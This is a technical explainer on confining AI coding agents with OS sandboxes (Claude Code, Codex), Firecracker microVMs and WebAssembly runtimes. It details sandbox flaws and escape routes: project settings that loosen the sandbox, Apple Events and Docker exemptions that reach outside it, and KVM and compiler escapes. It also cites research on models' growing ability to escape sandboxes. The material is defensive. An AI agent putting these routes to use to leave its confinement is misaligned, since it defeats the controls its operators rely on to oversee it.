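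The sandboxes also block writes to project files that the agent or git will later use outside the sandbox. A command that could rewrite Claude Code's settings could give the agent more access on its next run. Codex goes further and makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so an ordinary `git commit` needs approval.

The sandboxes that coding agents use change often. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) reported that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* records that Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115, and Landlock is now only a fallback. A likely reason is that Landlock's rules can only grant access. A rule that makes the project writable therefore makes `.git` writable too, whereas bubblewrap can make a folder read-only inside a writable one.

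Codex now also has named profiles that can block commands from reading chosen files, as OpenAI's *Permissions* describes. Turning on network access lets commands reach any host unless a further setting limits them to chosen ones. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox, allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### One policy and five commands

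Suppose a developer wants an agent's commands to write only in the project folder and to reach the network only through a proxy. In Claude Code, these settings do it:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org", "github.com"]
    }
  }
}
```

The limit on writing is already the default. The second setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, instead of running commands unsandboxed, as it normally would. The third prevents the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox.

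The proxy is a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Environment variables direct tools such as npm and curl to it, much as in the Windows prototype, but here the operating system blocks every other route. On Linux, the command's network namespace has no outside connection, and a relay carries the command's traffic to the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections to anything except the proxy. The proxy checks the requested host name against the list, looks up the host's address and connects. It rejects names that resolve only to the user's own machine.

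| Command | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| edit a source file in the project | succeeds | succeeds |
| read an SSH key in the home folder | succeeds | succeeds |
| install a package with npm | succeeds if npm writes only to the project | the same |
| start a web server | starts, but the developer's browser can't reach it | fails |
| push to GitHub over SSH | succeeds | fails |

The second result is the most likely to surprise the developer. The policy restricts writing and network access, and Claude Code has no built-in list of secret files, so the key stays readable until someone adds a rule blocking access to it. On Linux, such a rule may also break the last command, `git push`, which has to read the key. A developer can avoid the conflict by pushing over HTTPS with an access token. Claude Code can give the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token before forwarding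 the request to GitHub. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this.

Installing a package works because npm uses the proxy and the registry is on the list. npm may also need permission to write to a cache in the home folder. Any scripts the package runs during installation inherit the sandbox's limits. The package's code runs without those limits when the developer later starts the project from an ordinary terminal.

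The server behaves differently because Linux gives each command a private `localhost`, the address a machine uses to reach itself. On macOS, a setting that lets commands open ports also lets them connect to every other service on the developer's machine. The push fails on macOS because git's SSH connection can't authenticate to the proxy, but HTTPS works on both systems.

With Codex's defaults, the first two commands also succeed. The install and the push need approval because the network is off.

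### The case for fewer prompts

Operating-system sandboxes don't require building an image or starting a virtual machine. The agent uses the compiler the developer already has, and a sandboxed command starts almost as fast as any other. The agent also interrupts the user less. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox in October 2025, it argued that an agent inside enforced limits can run commands without asking about each one. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, cites Anthropic's internal testing, which found 84% fewer permission prompts. That figure measures the drop in interruptions among Anthropic's own users, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

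Fewer prompts may still improve security. People who approve dozens of harmless commands an hour tend to stop reading them, a problem OpenAI calls approval fatigue. A prompt also shows only the command's text, so someone who approves `npm test` can't tell what the project's test scripts will do. The kernel applies the same limits whatever the scripts do.

### Flaws in the products

The kernel enforces only the policy it receives, and several flaws lay in the software that prepares that policy or works alongside it.

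A downloaded project can include its own Claude Code settings, which come from an untrusted source. Before version 2.1.285, those settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after a user had turned them off. They could also redirect traffic to a different proxy, even where an administrator required the sandbox. Anthropic changed the rules so that projects can't turn those retries back on or loosen a sandbox that an administrator requires.

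Another flaw was that, until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy checked a host's name but not the address it resolved to, so an allowed name could lead to a private service on the user's own machine. The proxy now checks the address too. Codex makes a similar check, which OpenAI says reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The third group resembles the runc flaws of 2025, in which a trusted program followed a path that untrusted code could change. Codex can save the agent's final message to a file. It used to open that file after the agent's commands had finished, so a sandboxed command could replace the path and redirect the write. A change log that Navigara reproduces shows an October 2026 fix that makes Codex identify the output file before any command runs. Landlock had a related bug, in which moving folders out of a mounted directory could widen a program's access. The kernel's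 developers corrected how Landlock combines the rules for such folders.

### What the policy leaves open

The seven system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat the policy just as it can defeat a container. The kernel is more exposed than it is with Docker in one respect, because Docker's default filter blocks dozens of system calls, while Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional and blocks only Unix sockets.

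The sandbox policy also covers only part of the agent. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands and the processes they start. Built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers, helper programs that supply extra tools, run with the user's full access. OpenAI likewise relies on controls other than the sandbox for MCP servers.

The processes a command starts inherit its sandbox restrictions, but the services it sends requests to do not. On a Mac, a command that is allowed to send Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another, can use them to launch an application outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore blocks Apple Events by default. Access to the Docker socket similarly lets a command start processes outside the sandbox.

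Developers have to make exceptions for tools that don't work inside the sandbox. Anthropic's list of such tools includes `docker`, most database clients and, on macOS, some command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud. An exempted tool runs with the user's full access, and the agent may control what it does. If the developer exempts `docker compose`, for example, the agent can edit the project's compose file, which specifies what Docker starts, and then run the command outside the sandbox.

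Anthropic does not consider the built-in sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. It advises putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, and recommends a virtual machine when a security policy requires a separate kernel. Microsoft plans to add microVMs to MXC for higher-risk work, citing research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes.

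## How does a microVM give untrusted code its own kernel?

In a microVM, the agent's programs make system calls to their own complete Linux kernel, the *guest kernel*. Like any kernel, it is written to run at privilege level 0, but running at that level on the real machine would give it control of the host.

Hypervisors of the late 1990s worked around this in software, for instance by replacing the dangerous instructions in the guest kernel before they ran. In 2005 and 2006, Intel and AMD added processor features that made these workarounds unnecessary. Every microVM product relies on such features.

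### Guest mode and exits

With these features, a processor runs in either *host mode* or *guest mode*, each with its own privilege levels. The host's kernel runs at level 0 in host mode. In guest mode, the guest kernel runs at level 0 and the agent's programs run at level 3.

The guest kernel can therefore handle its own programs' system calls and faults directly on the processor at full speed. If the guest kernel does something that would affect the real machine, such as operating a device, the processor performs an *exit*, in which it saves the guest's registers, switches to host mode and continues in the host's kernel. An exit resembles the trap that takes a process into a kernel, but it leaves the whole virtual machine. The host decides beforehand which actions cause an exit.

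On Linux, the code that enters guest mode and receives the exits is KVM, a part of the host's kernel. KVM supplies no disks or network cards. A separate host process, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), sets up the guest's memory and emulates its devices. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, describes how the VMM devotes one thread to each virtual processor. In outline, the thread does this:

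```
repeat:
    reason = ask KVM to run the guest
    if reason is "device access": emulate the device
    if reason is "shutdown": stop
```

The guest may run for a long time between passes through this loop. KVM also handles many exits without involving the VMM.

### A second map for memory

The guest kernel gives each of its processes a memory map, as the host's kernel does. If these maps led directly to real memory, the guest could map in the host's kernel, so the processor applies a second map, which KVM controls. In the terms of *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, the guest's map translates guest virtual addresses to guest physical addresses, and KVM's map translates those to host physical addresses.

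Suppose a microVM has 512 MB of memory. To its kernel, physical memory runs from 0 to 512 MB. When Python reads a byte, the guest kernel's map might translate the address to 300 MB in guest memory, and KVM's map might translate that to 41,300 MB in host memory. The processor applies both maps in hardware.

The guest kernel can write any address into its own maps, but it can't reach the memory of the host's kernel or another microVM because the second map has no entries for it. Accessing an address without an entry causes an exit. KVM then supplies a page if the address is within the guest's assigned memory, or passes the access to the VMM if the address belongs to an emulated device.

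Before processors could apply two maps, hypervisors merged them in software into a single *shadow page table*, and had to update it whenever the guest changed its own map. KVM still contains the code for this.

### Reading the file inside a microVM

When Python calls `openat` on `clinic.rst` in a microVM, the call traps into the guest kernel without causing a VM exit. The guest kernel looks up the path in the file system on its virtual disk, checks the permissions and returns file descriptor 3. It handles the other six calls as well. If the file's contents are already in the guest's page cache, the host kernel is not involved in opening or reading the file.

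If they aren't, the guest kernel has to fetch them from the disk:

1. Its disk driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory, giving the position on the disk, the amount of data and the place in memory where it should go.
2. The driver writes to a register of the virtual disk to announce the request, which causes an exit, and KVM notifies the VMM.
3. The VMM checks the request and makes a system call to the host to read that part of the disk image, an ordinary file on the host.
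4. The data arrives in the guest's memory. The VMM marks the request as finished and raises a virtual interrupt.
5. The guest kernel copies 343 bytes to Python.

The request contains no path, only a position within one disk image. The guest can't name another file on the host.

The queue follows *virtio*, a standard for virtual devices. Older emulators imitated a real disk controller register by register so that unmodified drivers would work. A virtio driver is written for a simulated device, as Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains, and this makes the exchange simpler and more efficient. A virtual network card works the same way, with queues of packets instead of disk requests.

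Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how little of a program's activity reaches the host. They ran a trivial command and a Python script with numerical libraries 100 times each in a Firecracker microVM. The VMM made about 15,700 host system calls in the command test and 16,700 in the script test, and used the same 13 kinds of call in both. The script's own file operations stayed in the guest kernel.

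If code in a microVM exploited Copy Fail or the Unix socket flaw, it would therefore control the guest kernel and everything else in that guest, but not the host.

### Firecracker

Firecracker is a VMM that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for Lambda, its service for running customers' functions on demand. Lambda originally separated customers with ordinary virtual machines and each customer's functions with containers. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), this forced AWS to choose between security and compatibility, and fixed-size virtual machines were hard to pack efficiently. AWS wanted to give every function its own virtual machine, which had to run any Linux program unchanged.

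The usual VMM for KVM was QEMU, a large general-purpose program that emulates more than 40 devices. AWS kept KVM but replaced QEMU with Firecracker, which it released as open source in 2018. To build Firecracker, AWS started from crosvm, the VMM in Google's Chrome OS, and deleted the parts it didn't need, including support for USB, graphics processors and a protocol for sharing files. Prasakis lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the services that now run agents' code in Firecracker.

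Firecracker runs each microVM in its own process, with one thread for configuration requests, one for the devices and one for each virtual processor. The host's ordinary scheduler and memory manager allocate processor time and memory to these processes. Standard Linux tools can list and stop them, and killing one ends its microVM.

The simplest configuration consists of a guest kernel and a disk:

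```json
{
  "boot-source": { "kernel_image_path": "vmlinux" },
  "drives": [{
    "drive_id": "root",
    "path_on_host": "python.ext4",
    "is_root_device": true,
    "is_read_only": false
  }],
  "machine-config": { "vcpu_count": 1, "mem_size_mib": 512 }
}
```

The microVM has no network card because its configuration doesn't include one. Even code that takes full control of the microVM's kernel has no device to send a packet through.

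Firecracker has gained some devices since the 2020 paper, according to Firecracker's own documentation:

| Device | Purpose | In the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| block | disk | yes |
| network | network card | yes |
| serial port | text console | yes |
| keyboard controller, in part | restart signal | yes |
| vsock | direct connection to programs on the host | no |
| balloon | returns unused memory to the host | no |
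| entropy | random numbers | no |
| pmem | storage that the guest can address like memory | no |
| memory hotplug | more memory while the guest runs | no |

Firecracker still lacks the sound, video and USB devices that QEMU offers. The paper also listed PCI, the standard way of attaching devices to a computer, as missing. According to its kernel policy, Firecracker now offers PCI as an option that makes devices faster, but leaves it off by default.

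Agache and colleagues deliberately chose virtual disks over a shared folder because file systems are large and complicated, and a guest that can read and write only numbered blocks reaches much less of the host's kernel. As a result, a developer can't share a project folder directly with the agent. Someone has to copy the files into a disk image or send them over a network or vsock connection.

Vsock can replace the network. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox that gives each agent's job its own microVM, uses vsock so that the guest has only the channels the host offers. If a guest has a network card, Firecracker can limit the number of packets and the bandwidth, and can limit disk traffic in a similar way. It applies these limits on the host because code that controls the guest could bypass limits set inside it.

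### What happens if the guest takes over Firecracker?

Firecracker's device code reads requests that an attacker may have written. A bug there could let the guest take control of the Firecracker process, which runs outside the virtual machine and can make system calls to the host's kernel. AWS wrote Firecracker in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and added a program called the *jailer* in case an attacker still takes control of the process.

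The jailer starts as root and confines the Firecracker process with namespaces and cgroups, as a container runtime does. It limits the process to one directory, which holds little beyond the Firecracker program, the device for network connections and the microVM's own files. The jailer then switches to an unprivileged user and replaces itself with Firecracker, so no privileged helper keeps running.

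A seccomp filter restricts the system calls that Firecracker can make. It can be stricter than a container's filter because Firecracker is a single program and the calls it needs are known. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 kinds of device-control request, most of them for KVM. By May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 55 allowed system calls. According to Firecracker's documentation, each kind of thread gets its own filter before any guest code runs.

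The filter is less strict than the number of calls may suggest. In *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense*, the security blogger antiTree (2026) points out that it permits io_uring, an interface that can carry out some operations the filter blocks as ordinary calls. Docker's default filter blocks io_uring. Firecracker needs it only for an optional way of handling disk requests, which is still a preview feature, so most users would lose nothing if Firecracker's filter blocked it too. antiTree did not demonstrate an escape from a microVM and had not fully explored the separate restrictions that Firecracker places on io_uring.

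antiTree also describes a flaw in the jailer itself, which AWS fixed in 2026. On Arm processors, the jailer wrote a file and changed its owner while still running as root, without confirming that the path led to the intended file. The runc flaws of 2025 involved the same kind of mistake.

### Other VMMs

The "micro" in microVM refers to the VMM, according to the vendor Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*. A 10 GB Ubuntu system that boots under Firecracker counts as a microVM, and it has the same hardware boundary as any other KVM guest. QEMU also has a reduced machine type called microvm, which has no PCI and supports at most eight virtio devices, according to QEMU's *'microvm' virtual platform (microvm)*. The alternatives to Firecracker therefore differ mainly in their devices, how well they confine the VMM and which systems they run on.

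| | What runs the guest | What it shares with Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Kata Containers | KVM, with a choice of VMMs | can use Firecracker itself |
| Cloud Hypervisor | KVM and its own VMM | Rust, virtio and a good deal of code |
| libkrun | KVM on Linux, Apple's hypervisor on Macs | Rust, virtio and some code |
| Apple's Virtualization framework | Apple's hypervisor and VMM | virtio devices |

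Kata Containers lets Kubernetes users keep their container images and tools. It creates a virtual machine for each *pod*, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together, and a small program inside the guest starts the containers. An administrator can select Kata for particular pods through the same Kubernetes setting that selects gVisor, as Podala Narasimha describes. Kata Containers' threat model covers the VMMs QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and Dragonball. The choice of VMM determines which devices the guest can attack.

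Cloud Hypervisor, which began at Intel, suits larger and longer-lived machines. It can run Windows and can add processors, memory and devices to a running guest. Arrakis, a sandbox for AI agents, uses Cloud Hypervisor, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found seccomp filters on 32 of the VMM's 33 threads there.

libkrun is a library, so a program that loads it can act as a VMM itself. microsandbox builds on it to run container images in microVMs on Linux, macOS and Windows, without administrator rights or a background service. That is convenient on a developer's machine, but in May 2026 Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no seccomp filter on any of its 16 VMM threads. A guest that took over the VMM there would meet one barrier fewer than in Firecracker.

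Firecracker can't run directly on macOS because it needs KVM, which is part of Linux. Apple's Virtualization framework supplies the equivalent of both KVM and the VMM, and can share a Mac folder with a Linux guest. Sharing the folder saves the developer from copying a project into a disk image, but it also lets the guest send requests to file-sharing code on the host.

Linux containers on a Mac also need a virtual machine, which Docker Desktop supplies, because macOS has no Linux kernel. An agent that escapes its container reaches the virtual machine's kernel, not the Mac's, but it may find the developer's other containers in the same virtual machine. Prasakis's SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a separate product from Docker Desktop, run agents in microVMs instead.

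### A virtual machine inside a virtual machine

A machine rented from a cloud provider is usually a virtual machine, so running Firecracker on it means starting a guest inside a guest, which is called *nested virtualization*. KVM can do this only if the provider's hypervisor makes the processor's virtualization features available to the rented machine, and not every provider allows it. The customer can instead rent a *bare-metal* machine, a physical server on which the customer's own kernel runs in host mode. AWS's introductory example for Firecracker and Lambda both use bare-metal machines.

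A processor has only one guest mode, so the provider's hypervisor has to emulate a second. When KVM in the rented machine tries to start a guest, the processor exits to the provider's hypervisor, which checks the request and starts the inner guest. Exits from the inner guest also go first to the provider's hypervisor, which either handles them or passes them to KVM in the rented machine.

Memory now needs three maps, one each from the inner guest, the rented machine and the provider, but the processor can apply only two. The provider's KVM therefore merges the rented machine's map and the provider's into a shadow page table, and updates it as the rented machine changes its map. KVM doesn't use its shadow code for ordinary guests on modern processors, but it does for nested ones (trackr.live, 2026).

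Nesting thus adds old and intricate code to what the provider must trust, and that code processes tables supplied by the customer. Two of the KVM flaws disclosed in 2026, Zapscape and Januscape, were in this code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker needed kernel privileges in the rented machine to exploit Zapscape, which any customer has. Ubuntu told cloud customers that Januscape did not affect them if their provider did not allow nesting.

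A customer could attack the provider's hypervisor from the rented machine, but an agent in the inner microVM would first have to break out into that machine. The rented machine is itself one of the provider's virtual machines, and it may hold other agents' microVMs. The agent doesn't need to break out first if the operator lets it start virtual machines itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that arrakis allowed this by default, because programs in its guests could open `/dev/kvm`.

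Few agents need that ability, and an administrator can turn nesting off with a KVM setting. Services that depend on nesting then have to stop. For example, iximiuz Labs' online lesson *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* became unavailable when the site disabled nesting after the KVM flaws.

### What has to work correctly

The processor must enforce guest mode and both memory maps, and must not leak data between guests that share it. The second condition is hard to meet. Agache and colleagues recommend that cloud services stop two threads from sharing a processor core, avoid sharing memory pages between guests and turn on the Linux kernel's own protections, among other measures. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*, Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues report that many attacks that exploit such leaks still worked in their tests of Firecracker with the recommended countermeasures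 in place. These leaks matter most to a multi-tenant service, where the neighbouring guest may belong to an attacker.

KVM must also be correct, because it runs with the full privileges of the host's kernel and the jailer offers no protection if a guest exploits it. In the second half of 2026, researchers repeatedly disclosed KVM flaws that a guest could exploit. Wallen reports one of them in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*, and a later section examines the escapes.

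The VMM must handle every malformed request its guest can produce. If it fails, the jailer and the filter limit the damage, provided the operator uses them. An operator who starts Firecracker without the jailer has only the filter.

Each virtual device relies on drivers in the host's kernel. The host's file system and storage driver handle disk requests, although the guest chooses only the position and the data. A network card gives the guest more influence, because the guest composes whole packets that the host's network code must carry. Agache and colleagues accept that relying on Linux for these jobs enlarges the trusted computing base, but they preferred its well-tested components to writing their own. All virtual machines on a host share the host's kernel, a risk also described in Kata's threat model.

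Finally, operators must install the fixes. AWS replaces the whole system image on Lambda's hosts and then checks that the update has reached every machine. No Lambda microVM runs for more than twelve hours, so none can delay an update for long. Other operators depend on suppliers for fixes. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of E2B still used a Firecracker release it had adopted 399 days earlier.

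Fixes for the host's kernel can also arrive late. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) records that corrected kernels came out on 4 July and a working exploit on 6 July, while Talos Linux, a system for Kubernetes servers, still had no fixed release. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) reports that on 21 November Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix for another flaw, which affected AMD processors. Exploiting either flaw required nested virtualization, so operators who didn't need it could protect themselves by turning it off.

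## How does WebAssembly confine code inside one process?

Containers, operating-system sandboxes and microVMs rely on the processor's privilege levels or guest mode to confine the agent's code. WebAssembly code runs inside an ordinary process on the host, at the same privilege level and in the same address space as the program that loaded it. The main safeguard is a compiler that produces only instructions that stay within an assigned part of memory.

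### Software fault isolation

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) is about how to load other people's extensions into a program without letting a faulty one corrupt the program's data. The POSTGRES database, for example, ran functions its users had written. Running each extension in its own process would have protected the database, but sending one byte to another process and back took about 205 microseconds on one test machine, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary function call.

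They left the extension in the same process and changed its instructions instead. Each extension had one segment of memory for code and one for data, and all addresses in a segment began with the same bits. Before any write whose address it couldn't check in advance, their compiler inserted two instructions to overwrite those bits. With an 8-bit segment number, they would do this:

```
address = address AND 0x00FFFFFF    (clear the first 8 bits)
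address = address OR  0x12000000    (insert the segment's number)
```

An extension that tried to write to `0x56001234` would write to `0x12001234` instead, so it could damage only its own data. The compiler restricted jumps the same way. It also reserved registers for these addresses, so code that jumped past the first inserted instruction still couldn't produce an address outside the segment.

A verifier examined the finished machine code at load time and rejected any extension that lacked the protection. Extensions couldn't make system calls directly and had to call trusted code in the same process instead. The method slowed programs by about 4% on average, and a call across the boundary took about 1.1 microseconds. Preventing forbidden reads as well as writes raised the average slowdown to about 22% on one machine and 18% on the other.

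Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe's *Omniware* applied software fault isolation (SFI) to portable code for web pages. In 2006, McCamant and Morrisett's *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* extended it to x86 processors. Their instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can run a different instruction. Google's *Native Client* then used SFI for x86 programs in the browser.

### Validation

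The makers of the major browsers introduced WebAssembly in 2017 as a common format that doesn't depend on the type of processor. Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly*, describe its design. A program takes the form of a *module*, such as this one in WebAssembly's text notation:

```wat
(module
  (import "host" "read_file"
    (func $read_file (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
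  (memory 1)
  (data (i32.const 1024) "clinic.rst")
  (func (export "run") (result i32)
    i32.const 1024
    i32.const 10
    call $read_file))
```

The module has one 64 KiB page of memory, with the file name `clinic.rst` stored starting at byte 1,024. Its only function pushes the name's position and length onto a stack, then calls `read_file`, which the program loading the module has to supply.

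Before running a module, the WebAssembly runtime *validates* it. It goes through the instructions once and tracks the types of the values on the stack. The call to `read_file` needs two 32-bit integers (`i32`), so the runtime would reject the module if one of the two preceding lines were missing. The runtime also checks that every branch leads to the start or end of a block that contains it, which rules out jumps into the middle of an instruction or into another function. Rossberg and colleagues measured validation speeds of 75 to 150 MB per second.

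The runtime then translates the module into machine code itself, so unlike the earlier systems, it never has to trust or repair machine code from outside. It also keeps return addresses, which attackers often try to overwrite in ordinary programs, outside the memory the module can reach.

Validation can't determine the target of every call, because programs often choose a function while running. C programs do this with function pointers. In WebAssembly, a function pointer becomes an index into a table of functions, and the calling instruction specifies the type of function it expects. The runtime looks up the entry and stops the module if the type doesn't match.

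### Linear memory

A module keeps most of its data in *linear memory*, an array of bytes numbered from 0. A C pointer becomes a position in this array. For each access, the compiled code adds three numbers:

```
machine address = base + pointer + offset
```

The base is the address where the array starts in the process, and it is hidden from the module. The pointer comes from the running program, and the offset is a constant in the instruction. If their sum is past the end of the module's memory, the runtime must stop the module. The compiler can insert a comparison before every access to detect this.

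On 64-bit machines, the runtime can often omit the comparison. The pointer and the offset each have 32 bits, so neither can exceed 2³² − 1, and their sum can't exceed

(2³² − 1) + (2³² − 1) = 2³³ − 2,

which is just under 8 GiB. The runtime therefore reserves 8 GiB of addresses from the base onwards and makes everything beyond the module's actual memory inaccessible. The reserved addresses use no physical memory. If a module with 64 KiB tries to read at position 70,000, it hits one of these inaccessible *guard pages*. The processor raises a fault, and the runtime stops the module. Firefox reserves a little over 6 GiB, according to a comment in its source code on Searchfox, because it relies on guard pages only for smaller offsets.

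WebAssembly 3.0, released in September 2025, also allows 64-bit memories, according to Cloud Native Now's *WebAssembly 3.0 Delivers Major Performance and Language Support Upgrades*. No process has enough addresses to surround such a memory with guard pages, so the compiled code has to check addresses against the memory's bounds.

### Opening a file through WASI

A module can't make system calls, so it can affect the outside world only through its *imports*, the functions the host program supplies. The example module can't start unless the host program supplies `read_file`.

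WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of such functions for files, clocks, networks and other services. It relies on *capabilities*, which are handles that identify a resource and give the right to use it. These are different from Linux capabilities. An ordinary process starts with its user's broad permissions, as WASI's *Security* points out, but a WASI program starts with none.

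| WASI version | How the host program grants access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | hands over open folders and other resources at the start | legacy, but widely used |
| 0.2 (January 2024) | supplies separate groups of functions, such as files or networking | superseded |
| 0.3 (June 2026) | the same, but programs no longer pass a network handle with each call | current |

Since version 0.2, WASI programs can be built as *components*, whose files list the groups of functions they import. An operator can read this list before running the program.

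Suppose `reader.wasm` is a program that opens `clinic.rst` in the current folder. depasqualeorg's guide shows how Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, grants access to a folder:

```
wasmtime run --dir . reader.wasm
wasmtime run reader.wasm
```

With the first command, the program's library code finds a handle for the current folder and passes it, with the name `clinic.rst`, to an imported function. Wasmtime checks that the path doesn't lead out of the folder, opens the file through the host's kernel, and gives the program a handle for it. To read the file, the program calls another imported function, and Wasmtime copies the file's 343 bytes into linear memory.

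With the second command, the program has no folder handle to pass, so opening the file returns an error and no request for `clinic.rst` reaches the kernel. The user running Wasmtime may have permission to read the file, but the program can't use that permission. The Python line from earlier sections behaves the same way in an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.

When Wasmtime allows a file request, the kernel receives it from Wasmtime's own process and applies the user's ordinary permissions, so only Wasmtime's code keeps the program inside the folder. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, offers the same WASI functions and lets the caller list permitted folders. But Node.js' *WebAssembly System Interface (WASI)* warns that programs can escape its file restrictions in several ways, and tells users not to run untrusted code with it. An operator therefore needs to know how well a runtime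 implements WASI.

Wasmtime's *Security* explains that control sequences in a program's output can make some terminals write files or execute commands. Wasmtime replaces these sequences with harmless ones when the output goes to a terminal.

### Bugs inside the module

An attacker may be able to exploit a bug in a module even if the module can't harm the host. In *Everything Old is New Again*, Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020) distinguish *host security*, the protection of the host, from *binary security*, an otherwise benign module's resistance to attack. They found WebAssembly's binary security surprisingly weak.

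When a compiler turns a C program into WebAssembly, it places strings, arrays and much other data in linear memory, where the program can overwrite any byte. Ordinary processes can make constants read-only, put inaccessible pages between regions and place data at random addresses. Linear memory had none of these protections, and the compilers also left out a common check for overwritten stack data. As a result, some bugs were easier to exploit in WebAssembly than in an ordinary program.

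Lehmann and colleagues demonstrated complete attacks on vulnerable example programs in a browser, in Node.js and in a standalone runtime. In modules from real websites and large C and C++ programs, they found that about a third of the functions used the unprotected stack in linear memory. About half could be targets of indirect calls whose destination came from linear memory. The type check limits such a call to functions of the right type, but many functions share a type.

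wingolog's *on "binary security of webassembly"* (2020), a reply by a developer who worked on Firefox's WebAssembly engine, defends the isolation of the host. The developer's advice is to write modules in a memory-safe language such as Rust, or at least not to give unsafe ones dangerous imports. But running C and C++ is one of WebAssembly's main purposes, and the developer concedes that some buggy programs will always get through, so the missing protections would be worth adding. Six years later, *WADE* (2026) still lists random placement of memory among them. *An Analysis of Modern Web Security Vulnerabilities Inside WebAssembly Applications* (2026) studies how such bugs can lead to familiar attacks on websites, including SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command.

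This weakness matters less when the agent wrote the module, because the operator already treats that code as hostile, and hostile code can call all its imports without exploiting anything. The greater risk is in trusted code that handles untrusted data. For example, an agent might use a document converter written in C that has permission to upload its results. A malicious document could exploit a bug in the converter to make it upload the user's other documents, without any access to the rest of the host.

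### Is WebAssembly mathematically secure?

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in finance, calls WebAssembly a "mathematically secure sandbox", citing a blog post. The paper also says that WebAssembly's protected call stack makes hijacking a program's control flow "mathematically impossible".

WebAssembly does have an unusually strong mathematical basis. Its designers defined precisely what every instruction does and proved a *soundness* theorem about all valid programs. The theorem concerns a state of the program, made up of the contents of its memories, tables and variables, the current function's data and the remaining instructions. If the state is valid and should produce *n* values of certain types, there are only three possible outcomes:

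- After a finite number of steps, the program finishes with *n* values of those types.
- After a finite number of steps, the program stops with an error.
- The program runs forever.

These outcomes rule out undefined behaviour, such as jumping to an arbitrary address or reading beyond linear memory. Other researchers checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, and found a few minor bugs in the draft definition, which the designers corrected.

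The theorem allows endless loops, so a runtime must limit processor time separately. It must also limit memory. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) treats such limits as an attack surface. The theorem also doesn't cover the functions that the host program supplies. If `read_file` can return any file on the machine, a valid module can read every file.

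A module can't overwrite a return address, but Lehmann and colleagues showed that an attacker can redirect indirect calls to other functions of the same type, so the claim about control flow is also too broad.

Finally, the theorem is about WebAssembly's instructions, but the processor runs machine code compiled from them. A compiler bug can therefore break the isolation even if the proof is correct.

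### Flaws in Wasmtime

In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed two such bugs, both rated critical. Wasmtime is a project of the Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and universities. The Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) covers 12 flaws, three times as many as in all of 2025. The developers found 11 of the 12 with AI tools during a three-week search. Six of those 11 were in Wasmtime's two compilers, Cranelift and Winch.

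| Flaw | Where it lay | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34971 (critical) | Cranelift on Arm processors | any memory in the host process |
| CVE-2026-34987 (critical) | Winch | memory before or after the module's own |
| CVE-2026-34941 (moderate) | conversion of text passed between components | memory past the end of the text |
| CVE-2026-34988 (low) | reuse of memory by different modules | another module's data |

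In the Cranelift flaw, the compiled code calculated the same address twice, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34971*. It checked one result against the size of the memory but used the other, which could be different, for the access. The code could therefore access an address it had not checked.

The flaw affected only 64-bit memories. Julia's *Wasmtime*, the Julia language developers' copy of the advisory, adds that Wasmtime's default protections against processor side channels also prevented it. The Winch flaw affected only users who had chosen Winch over the default, Cranelift. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987*, a working demonstration existed for Arm processors, but the problem remained theoretical on x86-64. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, which most production systems have used.

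Other flaws show how much depends on the guard pages. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24116* describes a bug, fixed in January 2026, that made Cranelift load more data than the instruction specified. The load could reach outside the sandbox only if the guard pages were disabled, and even then the module couldn't read the extra data without another bug. In an older flaw, however, Cranelift could calculate a 35-bit address where the arithmetic above needs only 33 bits. According to GitHub's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8*, such an access could reach up to 34 GB, well past the guard pages. One temporary remedy was to reserve a 64 GiB guard region for each module, which reduced the number of modules that could run at once.

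Some flaws lie outside the compiler. CVE-2025-64345, fixed in version 38.0.4, concerns the functions that host programs use to create shared memory, judging by the references in Chainguard's *CGA-7254-cfg2-wcfv*.

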